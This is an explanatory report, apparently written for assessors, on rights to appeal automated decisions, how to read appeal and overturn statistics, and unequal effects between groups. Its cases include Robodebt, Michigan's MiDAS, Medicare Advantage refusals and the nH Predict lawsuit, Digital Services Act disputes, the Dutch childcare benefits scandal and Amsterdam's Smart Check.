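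The last step is taking the case to a body outside the organisation, which helps the individual most if that body can replace the decision. A tribunal or ombudsman often can, but a data protection authority may fine the deployer and still leave a loan refusal in place. If people must finish the internal appeal before going elsewhere, the deployer needs a deadline for answering, because otherwise it can block outside review by doing nothing.

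### Forms of the right to contest

Laws differ in how much of this procedure they prescribe. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify rights to contest by whether the law lays down detailed steps or leaves them open, and by whether it concentrates on procedure or also gives people substantive rights. They discuss four existing rights, which fit roughly like this:

| | Mainly procedure | Also grounds for winning |
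|---|---|---|
| Steps left open | Contesting an automated decision under the GDPR | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |
| Steps laid down | US copyright takedowns | US credit-card billing disputes |

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest a decision but doesn't specify how, or what would show that the decision was wrong. The right to be forgotten sets out the grounds on which people can have personal data erased but leaves companies such as Google to design most of the process.

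Under US copyright law, a user whose material a platform has removed after a complaint can send a counter-notice. The platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, without deciding who is right, unless the complainant goes to court.

Credit-card disputes give people the most protection. US law lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The cardholder has 60 days from the statement to dispute the charge in writing. The card company has to acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Meanwhile, it can't collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue.

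Detailed rules suit billing disputes because there are only a few kinds of billing error and a receipt can often prove them. They suit job rejections less well, since nobody could list every way a ranking might be unfair. But deadlines, suspension and the reviewer's authority don't depend on the kind of error, so a law can set those in advance and leave the grounds for appeal open.

### Current appeal rights

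None of the four main sets of current rules goes as far as the law on billing disputes.

| | Who can appeal | What they get | Who decides | Route outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | People subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest | A trained person with authority to change the decision | ICO or court |
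| Colorado's act | People with an adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Data correction, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Attorney General |
| California's rules | People subject to a significant decision without human involvement | Either an opt-out in advance or an appeal afterwards | A person with authority to overturn the decision | State privacy agency |
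| EU Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms, except small ones | A free complaint for at least six months after the decision | Qualified staff must supervise | Certified dispute body or court |

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed organisations to automate many more decisions, provided they offer safeguards. The ICO's draft guidance requires whoever reviews a decision to consider any new evidence from the affected person as well as the data the system used. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a basis for a future statutory code of practice.

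Unlike the UK safeguards, Colorado's right to human review applies whether or not a person took part in the decision, but cost limits it. The Colorado General Assembly had a sensible reason to exclude scores from the right to correction, since nobody can look up the true value of a prediction. But software can also miscalculate a score, as it did with child-welfare scores in Allegheny County. Someone with a miscalculated score has to rely on human review, and if the deployer shows that a review isn't commercially reasonable, the act gives that person no way to get the score changed.

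According to Staney, the rules, which have been adopted but are not yet final, give deployers 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. A court order has paused enforcement of the act until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

Zweifel-Keegan explains that California businesses must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to someone who can overturn it, and can choose which to offer. An opt-out suits people who expect the software to misjudge them, such as an applicant with an unusual career, while an appeal suits people who had no reason to worry until they were refused. A business doesn't have to offer either when it uses a tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform for a hiring or admission decision, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully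 discriminate. A rejected applicant would then have no right to an appeal under these rules, even if the tool had misjudged them.

The Digital Services Act covers blocked accounts and removed posts, which Colorado's act leaves out. Article 20 prohibits platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", but they can still use software for most of the process, and the required "supervision" could mean anything from reading each complaint to approving a batch. Users who lose can take the dispute to a certified outside body for free or for a small fee, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

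### What appeals cost

Deployers object to these rights mainly because of the cost. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told Colorado that businesses might have two months or less to prepare after the state settled its rules. To comply, businesses would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence, and track and document their work. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months and objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the costs. CCIA argued that if routine matters carried the same right to review as dismissals, companies would have less staff time for the people with the most at stake.

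The complaint about time is partly fair. As Byte Back pointed out in August, the act itself creates the right to human review from 1 January 2027, whether or not the rules are ready. Businesses have known since May that they would need reviewers, although they couldn't have known the exact deadlines or training requirements. CCIA's argument is a good reason to handle the most serious appeals first, but a weaker reason to restrict the right, because the act already excludes routine decisions that don't affect access to a service.

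Reviewing appeals also takes much less time than reviewing every decision. The bank in the first example refused 400 applicants, and 20 of them appealed. At an hour each, reviewing the appeals takes 20 hours, while reviewing all the refusals would take 400. Some of this saving may come from people who had good grounds but didn't appeal, so a deployer that writes clearer letters should expect more hours of review.

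Courts have long weighed the cost of a procedure against the harm it prevents. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. It ruled that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Under Colorado's August draft, whether a review was commercially reasonable depended on similar factors, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the evidence, and the deployer's capacity. The deployer had to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable when the denial of a basic need, such as housing, was severe and irreversible.

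Two of the draft's factors would affect deployers' incentives. The draft counted the marginal cost of a review, so a deployer couldn't use the thousands of other appeals caused by its own mistakes as a reason to refuse one. But it also counted the availability of qualified reviewers, which could reward a company for not hiring any. If a deployer says no reviewers are available, the assessor should ask how many it has tried to recruit.

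### Three things to correct

If the bank accepts the applicant's evidence and lends her the money, it corrects her outcome, but the false debt is still in the credit agency's records, and the bank's software will still accept the agency's next mistake. The person's outcome, the data, and the rule or model each need a separate correction.

Correcting the data doesn't automatically change the decision. Colorado's August draft addressed this by defining reconsideration as repeating the decision process with the correct data and requiring the deployer to send the person the result. This would be enough for the loan applicant, because the bank's formula would approve her. It wouldn't help someone whose data was right but whose circumstances the software couldn't take into account.

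Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects a record has to tell everyone it has disclosed the record to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Northgate therefore has to tell the lenders it supplied, but the bank, which received the false record, has no duty under Article 19 to tell Northgate. If the bank corrects only its own copy, Northgate's next monthly file may put the false €4,000 debt back. Another lender may also have used the debt to calculate a score and passed that score on. An assessor can test whether corrections last by checking a few corrected records three months later, at both the deployer and the source.

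**The rule or model.** If Northgate's software matched the applicant to the debt by name alone, it should also check dates of birth, or it will keep making the same mistake about people with common names. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires companies such as Uber to make this kind of correction. When a review finds that an automated decision infringed a worker's rights, the company must correct the decision or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

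A deployer can't make this correction unless it records why each appeal succeeded. A reason such as "debt matched by name only" tells the person who maintains the software what to fix, which "overturned" alone does not. Simply retraining a model on successful appeals is risky because people who appeal may differ from those who don't.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the agency corrected individual outcomes without changing the rule that produced them. From 2016, if people didn't explain why the income they had reported each fortnight differed from the annual income in their tax records, the software divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights.

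A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and correctly report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 per fortnight. The software would calculate a debt as if the person had concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. To disprove the debt, the person would have to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old.

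Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, identified the fault as early as March 2017, when he ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish the ruling, and the government went on using averages without appealing. In 2019 a nurse named Madeleine Masterton sued, and the government recalculated her debt as zero before a court could rule on the method. Deanna Amato's case settled the point in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging had not been a sufficient basis for her debt.

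When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of them may have been overpaid, since averaging works well enough for people with steady wages, but the government had no lawful basis for claiming the money on the basis of averaging alone. It agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

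Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, software that its unemployment agency introduced in October 2013. MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so people who lost a job partway through could appear to have been working while they claimed. It then sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire and could treat them as having committed fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

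Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and by 2017 the agency had reviewed 62,784 of its fraud findings. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, but staff still left thousands of errors in place. The agency refunded about $21 million. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

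Both agencies treated a failure to disprove the accusation as proof of it. False accusations therefore took the agencies little effort but put a heavy burden on the people accused. The practice also hid the fault, because an agency that counts silence as an admission will record its mistakes as successes. A deployer can avoid this by imposing a debt or penalty only when it has its own evidence, and by having someone contact people who don't reply.

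### Reopening decisions that nobody appealed

One successful appeal should be enough to reopen other decisions that the same error clearly affected. A caseworker losing a letter probably affects one claimant, but software that divides annual income by 26 affects everyone with irregular earnings, and the agency can find them in its records without waiting for them to complain. The ICO's draft advises deployers to monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a problem with the system, but it doesn't say what deployers should do for people who never asked for a review.

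When the cause is less certain, the deployer can check a sample. Suppose 12 appeals at the benefit office succeed in one month, and 9 of those claimants had recently moved house. The log lists another 150 paused claimants who had moved and didn't appeal. A caseworker re-examines 30 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 18 pauses were wrong. The true share could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, so even the low figure would mean about 63 wrongful pauses among the 150. Re-examining the other 120 claims at 25 minutes each would take 50 hours, a large part of the caseworkers' 120 hours a month, but the office has good reason to believe that most of these people are missing money they need for rent.

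People need to be able to rely on decisions that went in their favour, so when the office reopens old decisions, it should change them only to the claimant's benefit and handle any separate suspicion of fraud through the ordinary process. It should review decisions back to the date the fault began, which it can find only if it has kept a history of its software, data feeds and thresholds.

The office should also correct the claims itself wherever its records are sufficient. A letter inviting 150 people to apply for a review would again leave out those who have moved, can't read it or have given up on the office.

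## What appeal figures show

A benefits office's appeal figures leave out claimants who have moved, can't read its letters or have given up on it. If 60 of 600 claimants with paused payments appeal and 40 win, the office learns something about those 60 pauses but almost nothing about the other 540. Deployers and their critics still quote appeal figures as if the figures covered every decision.

The office's appeal rate (a) is 10%, because 60 of 600 claimants appealed, and its overturn rate (o) is 67%, because 40 of the 60 won. A third measure, the *time to remedy*, runs from the adverse decision until the person has what they should have had. It is harder to find because deployers usually stop logging a case once they decide the appeal. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives the dates for Darlene Buckner, a patient whose stay in a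 nursing facility the US insurer refused to authorise on 15 November 2023. Her appeal went in the next day and succeeded on 18 November, but she didn't enter the facility until about 21 November. The time to remedy was therefore about six days, of which the appeal took two. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) explains that she needed another referral because the hospital had already discharged her after heart surgery, and alleges that her condition deteriorated in the meantime. UnitedHealth says it doesn't know whether she deteriorated, but accepts that she was back in hospital by the end of the month.

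### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. About 33 million of them get it through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. Nearly all these plans require *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval before treatment, for expensive services such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Insurers must report the results to the government, which makes this one of the largest sets of appeal figures anywhere. The health-policy group KFF analysed the 2024 data in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026):

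| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Refusals appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Refusals overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

The appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers decide these appeals themselves, and every year since then they have overturned their own decisions in more than 80% of them.

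The figures don't show that about 80% of refusals are wrong, as a critic might conclude, or that patients and doctors accepted the 88.5% of refusals that drew no appeal, as an insurer might reply.

### How many refusals were wrong

Assume for now that every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. Let w be the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. Then:

share of all refusals that were wrong = a × o + (1 − a) × w

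The appeal figures include a and o but not w. If every unappealed refusal was right, w is 0 and the total is a × o, or 0.115 × 0.807, which is about 9%. If every unappealed refusal was wrong, w is 1 and the total is 1 − a(1 − o), or about 98%. The number of wrong refusals in 2024 could therefore be anything from 380,000 to 4 million. The critic's 80% is correct only if appealed and unappealed refusals were wrong equally often.

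The width of the range is always 1 − a, here 88.5 percentage points. The overturn rate moves the range but doesn't narrow it, so ranking insurers by their overturn rates is risky. KFF found the lowest rate at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (51.0%) and the highest at Centene (95.5%), but this doesn't show that Kaiser refuses more carefully. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of its refusals, so anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2% of its refusals could have been wrong.

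To narrow the range, someone has to re-decide a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose independent doctors re-examine 400 of them and find 80 wrong, or 20%. The estimated share of all refusals that were wrong becomes 9.3% + 88.5% × 20%, or 27%, with a range of about 24% to 31% allowing for chance. At half an hour per file, the check would take 200 hours. The sample has to be random because patients who volunteer for a re-check, like those who appeal, will differ from those who don't.

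### Why people don't appeal

An appeal rate may be low because decisions are good or because people don't know they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that hears disputes about social media, complained in its first report of platforms' "weak efforts to inform users about their rights", according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

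Cost can deter people who know their rights. A nursing-home patient who appeals the end of their cover has to leave or risk paying for every day they wait. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, appealed, and the complaint in their lawsuit puts their bills at $12,000 to $14,000 a month. Jackie Martin, another patient in the lawsuit, never appealed and, according to the complaint, died three days after going home. Appeal rates don't distinguish him from someone who agreed with the insurer.

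Fear is harder to document because people who are afraid of a deployer are unlikely to tell it so. A benefit claimant may expect an appeal to prompt a closer look at the rest of their file, and a driver may not want a reputation for being difficult with the company that assigns the work. (Some groups also appeal less than others, which is a matter of unequal effects.)

An assessor can test some of these explanations. The simplest way is to telephone a random sample of people who didn't appeal and ask whether they knew they could. A deployer can also send a clearer letter to a random half of the people it refuses. Suppose the benefit office does this with its 600 paused claimants:

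| | Old letter | Clearer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals | 30 | 90 |
| Successful appeals | 20 | 45 |
| Overturn rate | 67% | 50% |

The original decisions did not differ between the two groups, so the old letter was reducing the number of appeals. With the clearer letter, more people with weak cases appealed, which lowered the overturn rate, but 25 more claimants got their money.

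### What a successful appeal proves

The 9% floor depends on the assumption that every overturned refusal was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the required documents. If a doctor's office forgets to attach a scan and sends it only with the appeal, the refusal was reasonable given the file, even though the patient needed the treatment. An insurer may also approve cheap treatments on appeal because arguing costs more than paying. If half the overturned refusals had explanations like these, the floor would fall below 5%.

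The ceiling is also uncertain, because a reviewer who applies the same mistaken rule as the original decision-maker will uphold a wrong refusal. If every upheld refusal were wrong, the ceiling would be 100%. KFF's figure for overturned refusals also includes partial successes, so a patient who asked for 14 therapy sessions, got 10 and won one more on appeal would count.

Traditional Medicare, the government's own programme, overturned denials in only 28.7% of first-level appeals in 2022, so an overturn rate above 80% isn't an inevitable feature of prior authorisation. The comparison doesn't show that private insurers refuse less carefully, because traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for far fewer services.

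KFF also reports that one proposal in Congress would penalise insurers if appeals overturn their refusals too often. An insurer could respond by refusing fewer treatments that patients need, or by rejecting more appeals, which would improve its figures at the patients' expense. Regulators could avoid rewarding the second response by penalising errors that a random re-check finds.

### How much of this involves AI

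The Medicare Advantage figures don't show how many of the 4.1 million refusals involved AI. Insurers report totals for each contract with the government, without separating decisions by software from decisions by people, or one type of treatment from another. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning, most of them for prior authorisation and similar reviews. Because that percentage counts insurers rather than refusals, it would include an insurer whose software only approves straightforward requests.

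Two changes will improve the data but leave the main gap, because neither involves checking whether unappealed refusals were right. From 2026, insurers must publish the shares of requests they approve, refuse, and approve after an appeal. The government is also piloting more detailed reports by plan and service, and expects to extend them to all plans in 2027.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known claim about AI and appeals is that nH Predict, an algorithm used by UnitedHealth and owned by its subsidiary naviHealth, has a "90% error rate". Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. According to their complaint, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth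 let the prediction replace doctors' judgement, set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined those who missed it. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

The complaint alleges that internal appeals and administrative judges reverse more than 90% of refusals. It makes this claim "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but don't yet claim to have proof. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the figure is the share of challenged refusals that people won, not the share of all refusals that were wrong.

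The complaint pairs this with an appeal rate of roughly 0.2%, which it takes from a KFF study of a different market, the plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's rate for Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times as high, although it covers all kinds of treatment and the rate for nursing-home stays may differ. Even if both of the complaint's figures were right, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

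Another allegation in the complaint further weakens the inference. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, so that no case goes high enough to expose its methods to a court. If that is true, many of those reversals reflect the company's decision to give up rather than a judge's finding that it was wrong.

UnitedHealth denies the reversal figures. It says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, and that the complaint's second figure, a reversal rate above 80% for prior authorisation, isn't true of its own refusals. In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), it says that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions. This doesn't settle the matter, since a doctor can sign a refusal without exercising judgement.

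The case also shows that winning an appeal may help a patient very little. By UnitedHealth's own account, Frank Perry received notice on 10 May 2023 that his nursing-home cover would end, and the decision was overturned on 13 May. A new notice followed on 15 May, and he lost both appeals against it. His first appeal would still count as a success in the overturn rate. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issues new refusals after it loses appeals as a matter of policy, which it denies. An assessor can look for this pattern in any deployment by checking what happened to successful appellants in the month after they won.

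In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict was designed and used, and on the company's internal oversight of the tool. The order cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. It also accepts evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. Even UnitedHealth's overall appeal figures therefore wouldn't measure nH Predict's accuracy.

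On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. In the amended answer, filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth notes that the court hasn't certified a class, which means the plaintiffs can't yet sue on behalf of other patients. By then the court had not decided whether nH Predict determines coverage.

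### Appeals against social media platforms

In online content moderation, the overturn rate depends heavily on who hears the appeal and what they can see. According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30%. Over the same period, the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, roughly one for every 90,000 internal complaints.

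Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of those bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. It made 10,285 decisions on disputes involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned it | 1,714 | 17% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

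The Centre overturned 59% of decisions where it saw the content. The rate would be 88% if it also counted defaults, which it decided against platforms without seeing the content. Headlines about the Centre's first report in 2025 reported that platforms had lost more than three-quarters of cases, a figure that also included defaults. A default doesn't show whether the platform was right, so defaults create the same kind of uncertainty as refusals that nobody appeals. The share of disputed decisions that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if platforms were right in every default, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one.

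Even the 59% figure mostly reflects appeals from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, compared with 52% of decisions to remove a user's own content. For suspended accounts, the rate was 35%. That rate is based on fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 eligible users had asked for a review. In most of the remaining cases, the platform didn't provide the post that allegedly broke its rules.

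The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. During the year, it began accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and user groups encouraged people to file, so the increase doesn't mean moderation got nine times worse.

Its decisions took 65 days on average, too long to help someone whose post is about next week's election or a shop that sells through its account. Getting a remedy takes longer still, and how long is mostly unknown because the decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried them out. In December 2025, a Czech photographer filed a dispute over a picture that Facebook had removed, and got the picture back in March 2026.

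## Unequal effects between groups

A benefit office can truthfully report that half of all appeals succeed even if one group of claimants hardly ever appeals. To find disparate effects, an assessor has to calculate the usual rates separately for each group. Gaps can open at five stages:

| Stage | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| The system's output | Share of people accepted; share of qualified people refused |
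| Selection for review | Share of adverse outputs that a reviewer examines, and time per case |
| Overrides | Share of adverse outputs that reviewers change in the person's favour; catch rate |
| Appeals | Appeal rate |
| Results of appeals | Overturn rate; time to remedy |

For the first stage, the most common measure compares how often the system accepts people from each group:

selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

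Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for employment in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is a sign of discrimination. An employer that interviews 60% of one group and 45% of another has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. But the result depends on which outcome the assessor counts. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.89, although it refuses the second group twice as often.

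The ratio also doesn't show whether the refusals were wrong. Suppose 500 people in each group would repay a loan, and the lender refuses 25 of them in the first group and 75 in the second. It has wrongly refused 5% of those who would repay in the first group and 15% in the second. Researchers call this gap the *equal opportunity difference*, and Barach (2026) gives the formula in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The lender can calculate the difference only if it knows who would have repaid, and it seldom knows this about people it refused.

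At the second stage, a reviewer can treat every file fairly and still affect groups unequally. If software marks 60% of one group red but only 30% of another, and a recruiter skims the candidates marked red, the first group gets much less human attention.

Appeals can create a gap that wasn't there before:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 200 | 200 |
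| Appeals | 40 (20% of refusals) | 10 (5% of refusals) |
| Successful appeals | 20 | 5 |
| Still refused | 180 | 195 |

The system refused both groups equally often, and both won half their appeals, but Group B ended up with 15 more refusals than Group A. The four-fifths rule wouldn't detect this, because the final approval rates are 82% and 80.5%, a ratio of 0.98. The gap in rates is much larger among people who were wrongly refused. If 50 refusals in each group were wrong, and only people who were wrongly refused won their appeals, 30 of the 50 wrong refusals remain in Group A and 45 in Group B.

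### When people narrow or widen a gap

Human reviewers can reduce a disparity that software alone would have produced. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares decisions made by child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the software scored 15 or more out of 20. The gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the screeners' decisions, compared with 20 points under the software-only policy.

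The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, give these investigation rates for the reports where screeners had a choice:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
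| Software alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Screeners kept the software from widening the racial gap, but the gap in their own decisions was almost the same as before the tool arrived. They may have limited the software's effect partly by discounting old records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes one screener who considered a ten-year-old prison sentence irrelevant to a family's present situation. However, the researchers interviewed 13 staff in 2021, about three years after the decisions they were trying to explain. The analysis also uses corrected scores, but screeners saw faulty scores in some cases until December 2017, so some of their apparent disagreement with the software may be due to those errors.

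A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because children in one group may face more danger on average. The researchers tried to check this by looking at which children later entered foster care or were reported again, but an investigation can affect both outcomes. The overall result also changed with the data. The software alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second.

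Software can also help people treat groups more equally. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. The workers may have relied less on stereotypes once they had a benchmark. Scores may have little effect elsewhere. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Some of the teams had access to a score, but the researchers found only two cases in which a high score led caseworkers to change their decision.

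In Kentucky, judges' discretion widened the racial gap in release without money bail. Judges there already received a low, moderate or high risk rating for each defendant. In June 2011 the state began recommending that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which they had been doing in only 32% of those cases (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) used high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a comparison group. It found that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants.

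If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the racial difference in the recommendations' effect came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions in response to the recommendations, and when Albright allowed the response to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75%. An assessor who looked only for unequal treatment within each judge's caseload could therefore have missed most of the difference.

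Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political cover if a release went badly. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county was rural. A revised version, Albright (2025), omits the section on race, so this result deserves more caution than the main finding that the recommendation made judges more lenient.

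The studies give a deployer good reason to measure the gap between groups three times: in people's decisions before the system arrived, in the system's output alone, and in the final decisions. A deployer that measured only the final decisions wouldn't know whether to change the software, retrain the reviewers or do both.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority discriminated in choosing which childcare benefit applications to check, and appeals failed to correct this. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for closer checks. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later ruled that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory. An official examined the high-scoring applications but wasn't told why the model had selected them.

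Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model selected only some of these parents, and investigators also targeted every parent who used certain childcare agencies.

Parents faced several obstacles to redress. A parent who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents often didn't learn which document was missing, and some received case files with most of the text blacked out. If the tax authority decided a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused them an affordable repayment plan.

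Going to court didn't help much either, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Before then, a reviewer could apply the rule correctly and reject an appeal from a parent who had made a trivial mistake. A low overturn rate would have made the original decisions look sound. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

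Amsterdam officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The software was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the mistakes.

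The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

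| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

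These measures inevitably conflict to some extent if one group does need investigating more often. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group have made serious mistakes, compared with 40 of 100 in another. A model catches half the mistakes in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the correct applications. In the first group, 8 of its 38 flags are wrong (21%), and in the second, 12 of 32 are wrong (38%). The model makes both kinds of error at the same rate in both groups, but its flags are much less reliable in the second. To make its flags equally reliable without changing how often it flags correct applications, the model would have to catch a smaller share of the mistakes in the first group than in the second.

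That choice depends on the underlying figures being right. Smart Check's data came from past investigations, and the city admitted the labels were partly subjective. If investigators had judged migrants more harshly, some of the apparent difference between groups would come from their bias.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few deployers do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so keeping the old process would also have treated groups unequally.

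To correct the model, the city changed the weight of training examples based on the person's nationality and the result of the investigation. This nearly eliminated the nationality gap in the test data, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

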